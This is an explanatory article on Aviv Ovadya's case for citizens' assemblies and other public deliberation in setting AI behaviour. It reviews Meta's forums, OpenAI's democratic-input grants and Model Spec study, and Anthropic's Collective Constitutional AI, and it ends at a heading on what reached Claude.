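# Aviv Ovadya on citizens' assemblies and democratic input to AI

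## Who Aviv Ovadya is and what he proposes

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who argues that representative groups of ordinary people, chosen by lottery and given time and evidence, should help decide how AI systems behave and what rules govern them. He is the founder and chief executive of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes such processes to AI companies, governments and funders. His model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used on abortion and France on climate policy, and he wants to apply it to decisions that technology companies now mostly make alone.

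Ovadya earned two degrees in computer science at MIT and worked in industry before turning full time to the social effects of technology, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Aviv Ovadya* profile. He first drew attention by warning about fake audio and video. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) predicted an "infopocalypse", in which software would let anyone forge a world leader's order for a nuclear strike or a spouse's voice on the telephone. At the time, he was chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. The remedies he wanted included review boards for AI research, like those that vet medical studies, and technical systems to prove when and where a video was shot. By 2021 he had turned to the question of who sets the rules of the large platforms, and from there to AI.

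Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation advises funders, helps AI laboratories work out which decisions most need public deliberation, and introduces them to practitioners who can organise it. It does not primarily design or run deliberative processes itself, as stated in its *Frequently asked questions*. Members of its team have, however, designed or led more than 30 intensive ones for governments and public utilities, and co-written the United Nations handbook on citizens' assemblies, according to its *About* page. Its *Capacity-building* programme includes a network, run jointly with DemocracyNext, of people who build and study deliberation technology, and a map of the tools and research the field still lacks. The foundation also promotes the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much decision-making power has passed to a democratic process. In the long run it wants laboratories to make irrevocable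 commitments under which certain high-stakes decisions would automatically require public participation.

### Why someone has to choose an AI system's values

Alignment means making an AI system act according to chosen goals, values or principles. Engineers have to train the system to follow its principles, including common-sense ones that nobody wrote down. Someone also has to choose those principles and decide what happens when they conflict. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Ovadya (2023) accepts that companies can let individual users make some of these choices. But a system always has a base set of values, which guides its behavior even if the user changes no settings, and some of those values may have to override the user's wishes to prevent severe harm. He observed that, outside authoritarian states, AI companies were mostly the ones choosing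 these values.

Companies often say that they are "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings of the phrase. It can mean letting more people use AI, as when Microsoft promised to make it accessible to all. It can mean letting more people build AI, for instance by publishing a model for anyone to download and modify. It can also mean spreading the profits, or democratising governance, which is distributing influence over whether, how and by whom AI gets built, used and shared.

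The first three meanings are about access. A company can put a powerful model on millions of computers without consulting anyone about whether to release it, and wide access can conflict with what the public would decide. The paper's example is an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using one directly, while a malicious user could use it to design chemical weapons. A well-informed public might well prefer to restrict the tool and share the medicines. Democratic governance would then reduce access, and Seger and her co-authors hold that governance should take precedence, because wide access is only worth having where the people affected want it. They suggest using the term "broad accessibility" when the intended meaning is only "available to everyone".

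Seger drafted most of that paper. Ovadya conceived and drafted most of the part on methods, which contains a short version of his case for assemblies. Existing legislatures and regulators have authority only within their borders, while AI's effects cross them. Open consultations can be international, but participants select themselves, so they have a weak claim to represent anyone else. A group drawn by lottery from the affected population, which could be the whole world, is meant to address both problems.

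### How a representative deliberation works

In representative deliberation, people chosen by lottery learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a decision or recommendations. The lottery, called sortition, is usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly is a long form of this process that ends in jointly agreed recommendations.

The process starts with a remit, which is the question the group has to answer and the limits on its answer. One of Ovadya's examples is "Should we continue building nuclear power plants?" The organisation that commissions the process often writes the remit, though the AI & Democracy Foundation also allows for a standing rule that triggers a deliberation whenever a certain kind of decision comes up, or a separate body that sets the agenda. A company that writes its own remit can keep the decisions it cares about most away from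 the assembly. The foundation advises limiting remits as far as possible to questions of value, such as how to share benefits and burdens, and leaving technical predictions to experts.

Organisers then choose participants by lottery. In his 2023 essay Ovadya gives a range of 40 to 800 participants, who often spend forty hours or more on the task. (The foundation now describes a wider range, from tens to thousands of people over hours to months.) Keeping the group small lets organisers spend more on each member. They pay participants for their time and provide childcare, care for elderly relatives and other support, so that people without free weekends or spare money can also accept. This reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it. In the worked example in *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Ovadya's working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, organisers draw about 100 people from a pool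 of Facebook users who have signed up, so anyone who ignores the invitation can't be selected.

The same paper allots one to three weekends to learning, when participants read briefing material and question experts and stakeholders, meaning companies, campaigners, officials and others with an interest in the outcome. At least one more weekend goes to deliberation. Trained facilitators lead small groups that debate and rewrite proposals, and then the whole assembly votes. The experts do not vote. Ovadya describes the participants as a "democratic adjudicator" that weighs competing stakeholders against each other. Small groups meet in private, but the hearings are public, and broadcasting them is part of what he calls parascaling, or involving the wider population.

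In *Democracy as Approximation*, Ovadya (2024) compares deliberation with more familiar methods by how each uses people's attention. In an election, every voter gives a little attention to picking a few representatives, who can then study the issues full time but also have to please donors and keep their seats. In a referendum, everybody gives a little attention to each question. In a deliberation, a few people give a great deal of attention, but Ovadya concedes that most of the public never gets to take part. Ordinary opinion polls also use a sample, but they record what people already think, usually before they have had any reason to study the matter.

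The deliberative poll is closer to an assembly, with much the same sampling, briefings and group discussion. But its participants choose among items on a list, whereas assembly members usually draft their own report. The organisers of a deliberative poll therefore do most of the writing, which gives them considerable power. This is relevant to the largest precedent Ovadya cites.

The 2021 paper relies on a 2019 review in *Science* by John Dryzek and colleagues as evidence that ordinary people can do this work. The review reported good-quality deliberation even in multilingual and deeply divided settings, and found that deliberation can overcome polarisation. Those cases show that participants are capable, but they are weaker evidence about whether a private company would follow their recommendations.

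### The argument of "Reimagining Democracy for AI"

In the 2023 essay, Ovadya connects all this to a larger fear that AI could end badly in one of two ways. In the first, which he calls autocratic centralisation, a few powerful corporations or authoritarian states control extremely capable systems and answer to nobody. In the second, ungovernable decentralisation, everyone has unrestricted access to the same systems, safeguards fail, and somebody uses one to do massive and irreversible harm. The usual remedy for either danger tends to increase the other. Releasing models openly breaks up corporate control but makes misuse harder to stop, while restricting access makes misuse easier to stop but concentrates control.

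His third path combines "democratic centralization and democratic decentralization". He never defines these terms, which is a weakness because the essay relies on them so much. Judging by his examples, he means that a publicly accountable process would set common limits on the most dangerous uses, and users and communities would make other choices themselves. He is clearer about what the path requires, which is investment in four innovations. He says these are a foundation for solving the problems of AI but do not solve them by themselves.

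The first innovation is representative deliberation, and the others largely exist to make it workable. Running a deliberation across many languages and cultures is very hard, so the second innovation is AI augmentation. Software can interpret between participants in real time. Collective-response systems such as Polis and Remesh, in which many people submit statements and vote on each other's, can find points of agreement in groups far too large for a conversation. Language models can propose wording that a divided group might accept, and may take over some of the work of human facilitators, who are expensive and slow to train. Ovadya admits that using AI to govern AI calls for caution, but he thinks it may be necessary if governance is to keep pace.

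Third, he describes what he calls democracy-as-a-service, in which outside organisations run the process for whoever commissions it. Groups such as newDemocracy and Healthy Democracy already do this for governments. The arrangement would appeal to a company because few people would be convinced by an assembly that the company's own staff had recruited, briefed and moderated.

The fourth innovation, platform democracy, is the oldest of these ideas and dates from the 2021 paper. Technology companies make rules for billions of people who never chose them. Giving politicians that power is also risky, because they have their own reasons to want control over what people can say and see. Ovadya proposes that companies convene assemblies of the people their rules affect. In his example, Mark Zuckerberg gives an impartial organiser a fixed sum to find out which political advertisements Facebook should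 allow in the United States, and with what targeting. Zuckerberg makes a public commitment before the assembly meets, so that its recommendations are more than advice. He might promise to adopt every recommendation that wins more than 70% of the vote, to explain in detail why Facebook has rejected any that won more than 50%, or both.

### A quarterly AI constitution, and agreements between countries

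Under Ovadya's plan, a company such as OpenAI or Google, or several companies together, would convene a deliberation every quarter and use the results to update its AI constitution, a written list of principles used to train an AI model's behaviour. He gives this example in a single sentence, so the details here come from steps he describes elsewhere. The company pays an outside organiser. Because the date is already set, the organiser can recruit participants in advance and settle the remit just before the start, so an urgent question does not have to wait while someone sets up a process. The remit might resemble one he posed for platforms in 2021 on how to weigh privacy against safety. Participants hear from the company's engineers and its critics, argue, and vote on principles. The company then revises the constitution and trains its models on the new text, and another group can address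 any problems three months later.

The quarterly timetable is tight. In 2021 Ovadya estimated that a whole assembly, from launch to result, could take under three months for one platform in one country. To meet it, a group spread over dozens of languages would need the AI augmentation to work very well. The quarterly example also leaves out the advance commitment that was so important in the Facebook case, so a company could hold the deliberation and still keep its old constitution. A better list of principles also does not make a model follow them, which Ovadya counts among the significant technical problems still to overcome.

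He proposes a similar process for rules that no single company can make. His example is a requirement to train AI systems to refuse to help develop chemical or biological weapons. Openly released models are the hard case because people have already retrained some of them to remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after its release. One developer's decision can therefore affect the whole planet. For this reason, some people want a global ban on building or openly distributing certain systems, while others value open models for research and as a check on corporate power. Ovadya suggests that the United Nations or a coalition of other bodies convene deliberations to find points of global agreement. To avoid overreach, he would limit global rules to matters that significantly affect everyone.

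Among authoritarian governments, Ovadya thinks China's might take part, since parts of the country have held deliberations before and Chinese citizens joined a pilot of a global assembly on climate. But he expects its government to insist on controlling what the Chinese public hears about the results. This is a thin basis for optimism about a treaty, and he offers the assemblies as a complement to ordinary diplomacy. Landemore and Tang (2026) have since advocated the idea too. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, they call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. They think each laboratory and each country would gladly slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same, but that they lack a witness whom all sides believe. Ovadya's essay puts more weight on settling which rules people could accept.

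### The Twitter pilot and Meta's Community Forums

The 2023 essay followed two attempts at platform democracy, the first of which produced nothing. In a June 2022 talk, also called *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya said that he had been working with large platforms to start pilots. That month he told the journalist Casey Newton that several were actively evaluating the idea, as Newton reported in Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy*. One was Twitter, where Ovadya helped set up a pilot, but the company changed hands later in 2022 and the pilot stalled. A process that depends on the goodwill of a company's leaders can end when they leave, which may be why his foundation now talks of irrevocable commitments.

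Meta went further, bringing together about 250 people from five countries between February and April 2022. They met online over two weekends to consider what Facebook should do about misleading climate information. They voted on options Meta supplied, and the company would not tell Newton what they chose, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran the pilot, reported that a clear majority of participants wanted Meta to use such processes for other decisions, provided it acted on their recommendations.

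The much larger Community Forum on the metaverse followed in December 2022. It is the main precedent in Ovadya's July 2023 essay for WIRED, *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*. More than 6,000 people in 32 countries spent a weekend discussing how far a platform owner should police bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in private, members-only spaces. Ovadya counts 19 languages, while Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum with Meta, counts 23. Participants discussed 56 policy proposals in small video groups moderated by software and questioned panels of experts. They rated the proposals before and after the discussions, and a matched control group filled in the same questionnaires without deliberating.

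Some opinions changed a good deal, with support for giving platform owners access to video recordings from members-only spaces rising from 59% to 71%. Participants remained wary of harsh penalties, and even after discussion only 43% wanted to remove spaces where bullying kept happening. Afterwards, 82% said they would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions.

That last figure shows that people across many countries liked the format, but not that the forum changed what Meta did. The forum was a weekend-long deliberative poll on a prepared list of proposals, and neither Meta nor Stanford describes any advance promise to adopt the results. The only product change Meta credits to it is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual spaces. Ovadya called the process far from perfect, "including in its democratic bona fides", but still a valuable first step. His own role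 in it is unclear, since Stanford names Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team as its partners, while his foundation says only that it has supported Meta in piloting deliberation.

Meta has since used the format for questions about AI, with fewer participants each time. In October 2023 it asked 1,545 people in four countries what principles should guide how generative AI deals with users. A 2024 forum on AI agents had 887 participants in five countries, and an industry-wide forum in November 2025 had 503 from India and the United States.

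## Alignment assemblies and OpenAI's 2023 grants

While Meta was running its forums, a new nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), started taking public opinion to the companies that build AI models. They called its processes alignment assemblies. The name refers to both the aim, aligning AI with collective values, and the method, assembling ordinary people to talk about it. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* argues that a handful of firms were making decisions that affected everyone, while legislation took years to catch up. CIP wanted to put public views directly in front of AI companies and policymakers within months, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic.

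The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran five processes in 2023, according to its *Alignment Assemblies*. One gathered views on AI and democracy from people connected with the White House's Summit for Democracy. Another, with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, asked how government policy should respond to generative AI, and a third asked how Creative Commons should respond when developers train AI on work under its licences. CIP also collected principles for training a model with Anthropic and ran a process about risk with OpenAI.

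These assemblies are CIP's programme, not Ovadya's. The team CIP named at the outset was Siddarth, Huang, Kinney Zalesne, Tantum Collins and Audrey Tang. Ovadya did, however, co-write the paper on the meanings of "democratising AI" with Siddarth and others. From March 2023 he also belonged to the Deliberative Alignment Forum, a discussion group that met regularly for seven months and included Huang and two OpenAI employees, Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) came out of the forum, and its co-authors include Ovadya and CIP's Flynn Devine. The paper calls for powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", meaning everyone's considered preferences about the future, but takes no position on how to combine conflicting preferences.

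### The June 2023 assembly on AI risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans, matched to the census by age, gender, income and region, what would make AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience". According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), this meant the company would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the findings, but it did not promise to adopt any of them.

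CIP hoped to learn which risks most needed evaluations, the tests that measure how a model behaves. Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that Siddarth thought it useless to ask the public directly what evaluations they would design. So participants completed a sentence that began "I want to make sure" on All Our Ideas, a website where voters choose between two statements at a time and every statement is ranked by how often it wins. Voters could also add statements. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five.

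The winning statement was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a proposal to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk. Misuse, including disinformation and violence, was the highest-ranked risk.

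This kind of ranking shows which statements people prefer to others on the list, not how many people want a particular law. CIP also removed statements that it thought nobody could act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so participants who wanted development to stop could only choose between ways of making it safer.

Six participants then joined a roundtable with OpenAI. They came from the volunteers who had replied first, so they were less representative than the original sample. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to remember routes, and feared that she was already losing the habit of forming her own opinions. Another worried that governments would defer to AI because it made better decisions, leaving people with no control over their lives.

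CIP made six recommendations, and the roundtable gave feedback on them. The recommendations included evaluating models for overreliance, monitoring them after release, and sharing data on how people use them with outside researchers and government bodies. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it did not name any evaluation it would build or give any dates.

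The citizens' assemblies that Ovadya favours are much longer, and their members usually write the recommendations themselves. Most participants in the June process compared statements on a website, without a learning phase or discussion, and CIP's staff did the writing, so the process was closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly. It had one advantage over Meta's forums, where participants voted on a prepared list. The June participants could raise their own concerns, and those were the most popular. Many were about governance, which no test of a model can measure, so the answers went well beyond CIP's original question.

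### Ten grants, with no promise to use the results

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm also offered other groups ten grants of $100,000 each to prototype a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code.

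The suggested questions included when an assistant may give medical advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and what an image generator should draw when somebody asks for "a CEO". All were about model behaviour, which OpenAI chose because it could compare a modified model with the original. The list did not include whether to build or release a model. OpenAI also favoured processes that could run online for large numbers of people, while accepting that such processes might lose some benefits of meeting in person.

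OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions" and that the answers mattered less than improving the methods. This was much weaker than the advance public commitment Ovadya had proposed for Facebook.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten teams, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team borrowed from case law, collecting difficult requests and judgments on how an assistant should answer them. Another paid African artists for contributing to machine learning about their work.

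Ovadya was involved with both OpenAI and one of the teams it funded. OpenAI thanked him in the programme's announcement and its summary of results, without describing what he did. His biography at the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists "supporting Meta and OpenAI" in pilots among his recent work. A list of the winning teams, copied in Scrapbox's *openai/democratic-inputs*, names him as one of the four members of Collective Dialogues. The team's report, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), describes a smaller role. It says he "advised on process design and implementation", while Andrew Konya built the AI tools and Konya, Colin Irwin and Lisa Schirch designed and tested the process.

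He is therefore not an independent judge of the OpenAI programme, and especially not of Collective Dialogues. The project used methods he had helped develop, so its success would also support his own ideas. Konya had a stake too, as co-founder of Remesh, the company whose software ran the dialogues. The team published its code and data, which lets others check the figures, but it designed and ran the evaluation itself.

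### Collective Dialogues, from question to policy

The team wanted some of the benefits of a citizens' assembly with far less time and money. It ran the whole process three times with samples of Americans to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information.

Each run began with an online dialogue among 250 or 300 people about a question, such as how an assistant should respond to requests for medical advice. Participants read a short introduction to the subject, then typed answers to open-ended questions and voted on each other's answers. Because there were hundreds of answers, each person voted on only a few, and a machine-learning model estimated how they would have voted on the rest.

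The next step was bridging-based ranking, which favours answers that appeal to groups that may otherwise disagree. The team divided participants by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and scored each answer by its support in the least favourable group. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the shares of each group that agree with an answer, its score is

*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans like one answer, while 65% of each party like another. If party is the only grouping considered, the first answer scores 50 and the second 65, even though the first could well have more supporters overall.

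GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, summarised the top answers and drafted policy clauses from them. The software also estimated how strongly an answer supported each clause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied this by the answer's bridging score. For example, one answer strongly supported a clause on citing reputable medical sources (0.8) and had a bridging score of 0.6, so the clause received 0.48. This usually produced a ranked list of 30 to 40 clauses, from which the team selected 7 to 15.

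Experts then suggested changes. A doctor pointed out that the medical draft didn't define the "trusted sources" the assistant was supposed to use, so the team ranked them, with medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last. Another 250 or 300 members of the public criticised the revised draft and gave reasons for and against it. After a final round of edits, 1,000 people read the policy with a selection of those reasons and voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

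The final votes were as follows.

| Policy | All participants | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% |

Support was at least 72% in all three political groups, even on vaccines. A clause calling for regular updates as AI changes averaged 85% support across the three policies. The doctors' hierarchy of sources in the medical policy had less support, at 64%.

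At the programme's demonstration day in September 2023, the team was unsure whether it had found a good method or just an easy topic, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023). It chose vaccines as a harder test. The result is encouraging, but people on opposite sides can accept many of the vaccine clauses, such as linking to sources and recommending a medical professional. The ranking selects for such clauses. Konya and colleagues concede that the process does not directly supply an answer when the public has no common ground but somebody still has to decide.

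The sample is another reason for caution, because Hispanic people made up 7% of participants but 19% of the population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general. The team also found that support for a policy rose after people evaluated its clauses one by one, and took this as basic evidence of deliberation. People may have been reflecting, or they may have found it harder to reject a policy after agreeing to most of its parts.

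Every session also included a small group who believed it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. They were outvoted each time. Bridging did not help them because it protected demographic groups. If people with a strong minority view are scattered across parties, ages and religions, no single group's score will reveal them. The team notes that software can instead group people by how they vote, as Polis does, and this might have made the objectors visible. OpenAI would still have had to decide how much weight to give them.

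Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000. Konya and his co-authors compared this with citizens' assemblies that take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The actual gap is smaller, since the team's itemised figures cover only recruiting participants. The cheaper process also left out much of what an assembly does. Participants exchanged text through a platform and never got to know each other, all received the same brief introduction, and GPT-4 and the team wrote the policy. The facilitators chose the briefing material, the experts (through personal contacts) and the clauses that went into the first draft. Ovadya's 2021 proposal would divide such work between an impartial organiser and the participants.

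### What the other teams ran into

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach deeper values, which are harder to change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes of view. Ovadya's quarterly deliberations would help detect those changes. But if answers can shift within a day, a company also needs a way to tell whether a new result reflects a considered change of mind or an accident of timing, and a quarterly timetable doesn't provide one.

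Recruitment was also difficult. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. An online sample can therefore be too favourable to AI even if it matches the census on age and gender. Most teams also had serious trouble reaching people with little or no internet access.

The Philippine news organisation Rappler held discussions online and in person. Its team struggled to transcribe them because speech-recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Ovadya's plans for a global assembly rely on AI to interpret between participants, so speakers of languages that the software handles badly would have less influence, even if the lottery had selected them fairly.

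To avoid forcing everybody into a single consensus, the Generative Social Choice project used a language model to produce a short list of statements that together represent a population. The process has a mathematical guarantee that if a group is large enough to deserve a place on the list and could unite behind some statement, its members will not all be left with statements they dislike. The guarantee holds only if the language model finds a unifying statement wherever one exists. A method like this could represent the objectors in Collective Dialogues if there were enough of them, though a company would still have to turn a list of differing views into one default behaviour.

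Participants also had mixed feelings about using AI in the process itself. Some were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it. The Collective Dialogues team reported that people still saw the process as legitimate when humans handled certain steps, such as expert review and the final vote. In two of the projects, taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

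### From the grants to OpenAI's Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team, which would build a system to collect public input and use it to shape OpenAI's models. The team planned to test the grant teams' prototypes as part of this work. Teddy Lee, a member of the team, explained its purpose in a talk that April, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He used the four meanings of "democratising AI" from the paper by Seger, Ovadya and their colleagues, and agreed with them that governance matters most. He said that a free version of ChatGPT gives people access, but whoever controls the decision to offer it can take that access away. He also gave commercial reasons for seeking public input, such as making models more useful in local markets.

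The work that followed centred on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some of the changes in the version it released that February. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account of a public-input study, which recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

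Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on disputed subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Spec or deliberate together. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its choices matched the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure measures agreement on answers to prompts OpenAI had chosen, not the share of people who endorsed the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec.

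Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed edits, which OpenAI reviewed internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content about any politician or party for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

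OpenAI turned down or postponed two more substantial requests, according to the same summary and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted models to produce more tailored political content, which the company rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

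There is a good case for the decision on political targeting. Participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But in a citizens' assembly, OpenAI's staff could have put that argument to the participants, who could have changed their minds or proposed a safeguard. Instead, the company weighed the objection privately and did not take its final proposals back to the people whose views they were meant to reflect.

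The documented effects on policy are therefore some changes to the Model Spec in February 2025 and a promise, made that August, of further edits. OpenAI's August account reports no measured change in a deployed model's behaviour as a result. Its 2024 summary of the grants does not mention any decision to adopt the Collective Dialogues guidelines on medicine, war or vaccines.

OpenAI has since used the August study's data to measure its models. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released 986 of the prompts with around 15,000 criteria for a good answer, many of them written by participants, and used the criteria to score answers from models in the GPT-5 family. In a follow-up test, 982 people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria show where a model departs from what participants wanted, but OpenAI has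 not committed to closing the gap. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

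## Collective Constitutional AI and the Democracy Levels scale

OpenAI's trials produced guidelines and proposed edits, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) trained a language model on principles that members of the public had written. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model produces two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Until then Anthropic had chosen the principles itself. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the written principles as the project's attraction, because changing them is a direct way to steer a model.

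The fullest account is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) by Huang, Liao and colleagues, who ran the experiment as staff of the two organisations. They do not list Ovadya as an author or thank him.

### Recruitment and voting

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Staff also required participants to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT. But many more people would have heard of ChatGPT than would have recently read about and discussed AI, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than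 most Americans.

On the website, participants read the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and learned that the rules would directly instruct the chatbot's behaviour. They voted on statements in Polis, choosing agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own. Staff wrote 21 seed statements because people in the pilots had not known what to propose. Seven came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were deliberately controversial, such as one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

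Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, though its totals work out to 38. Participants did not talk to each other or see examples of how a model behaves. Huang and colleagues suggest adding both in future.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Staff then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, using criteria they had set beforehand, which left only 275 statements. Some of these judgements were about substance. For example, staff cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. An AI agent that can send email could report illegal activity, and a public vote might help to decide whether it should.

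To choose among the remaining statements, staff used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants by how they had voted, which produced one large opinion group and another about half its size. The score of a statement *s* is the estimated share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | A, *s*) × *P*(agree | B, *s*)

Like the bridging score in Collective Dialogues, this favours statements that both groups accept. Grouping people by their votes instead of their demographics can reveal a minority spread across demographic groups, but with only two voting groups, a small minority could still be absorbed into one of them.

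Staff counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then added public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two texts to be comparable and were wary of disrupting a training method built for a document of that length. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this cut-off is much stricter than a majority. Its drawback is also different, because it excluded anything Americans seriously disagreed about. The seed statements on marginalised communities and free speech are both missing from the final text. A model still has to respond when a user raises such a subject, and the public constitution gives it little guidance.

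Next, staff merged statements that made the same point, so that no idea would count several times just because many people had thought of it. Anthropic's constitution has no such rule, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Staff gave every public principle equal weight, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people probably cared about some more than others. The principle of choosing the "more convenient" response therefore counts as much as the one against endorsing torture.

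Finally, staff rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They changed as little as they could, but the format turns a prohibition into a preference. One seed statement said that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident about it. The final principle favours the response least likely to provide information without that confidence, so the model learns to prefer one response even if both do so.

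The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. Staff judged that roughly half the ideas in the two overlapped. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) notes that the public text puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic had four principles about avoiding offence to people outside the West or in poorer countries, and three about not posing as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The public text has no equivalent of either set, though staff had put a seed statement on each subject to the vote, which was open only to people in the United States.

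### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random seeds. The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively.

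Human raters who chatted with both found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution was ahead by 22 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, and the gap was only just statistically significant. It corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

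The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that do not contain enough information to answer, and checks whether a model relies on a stereotype instead. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. However, a model that is more likely to withhold judgement would also tend to do well on a test like this, and the public model seems to have withheld judgement more often on political questions.

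Huang and colleagues tested the models' political leanings with OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. They suggest this is probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Training on the public's principles therefore made the model's answers slightly less like the public's. This is consistent with participants' request for an impartial assistant, which need not share their opinions.

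The public model answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use. No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

### What reached Claude

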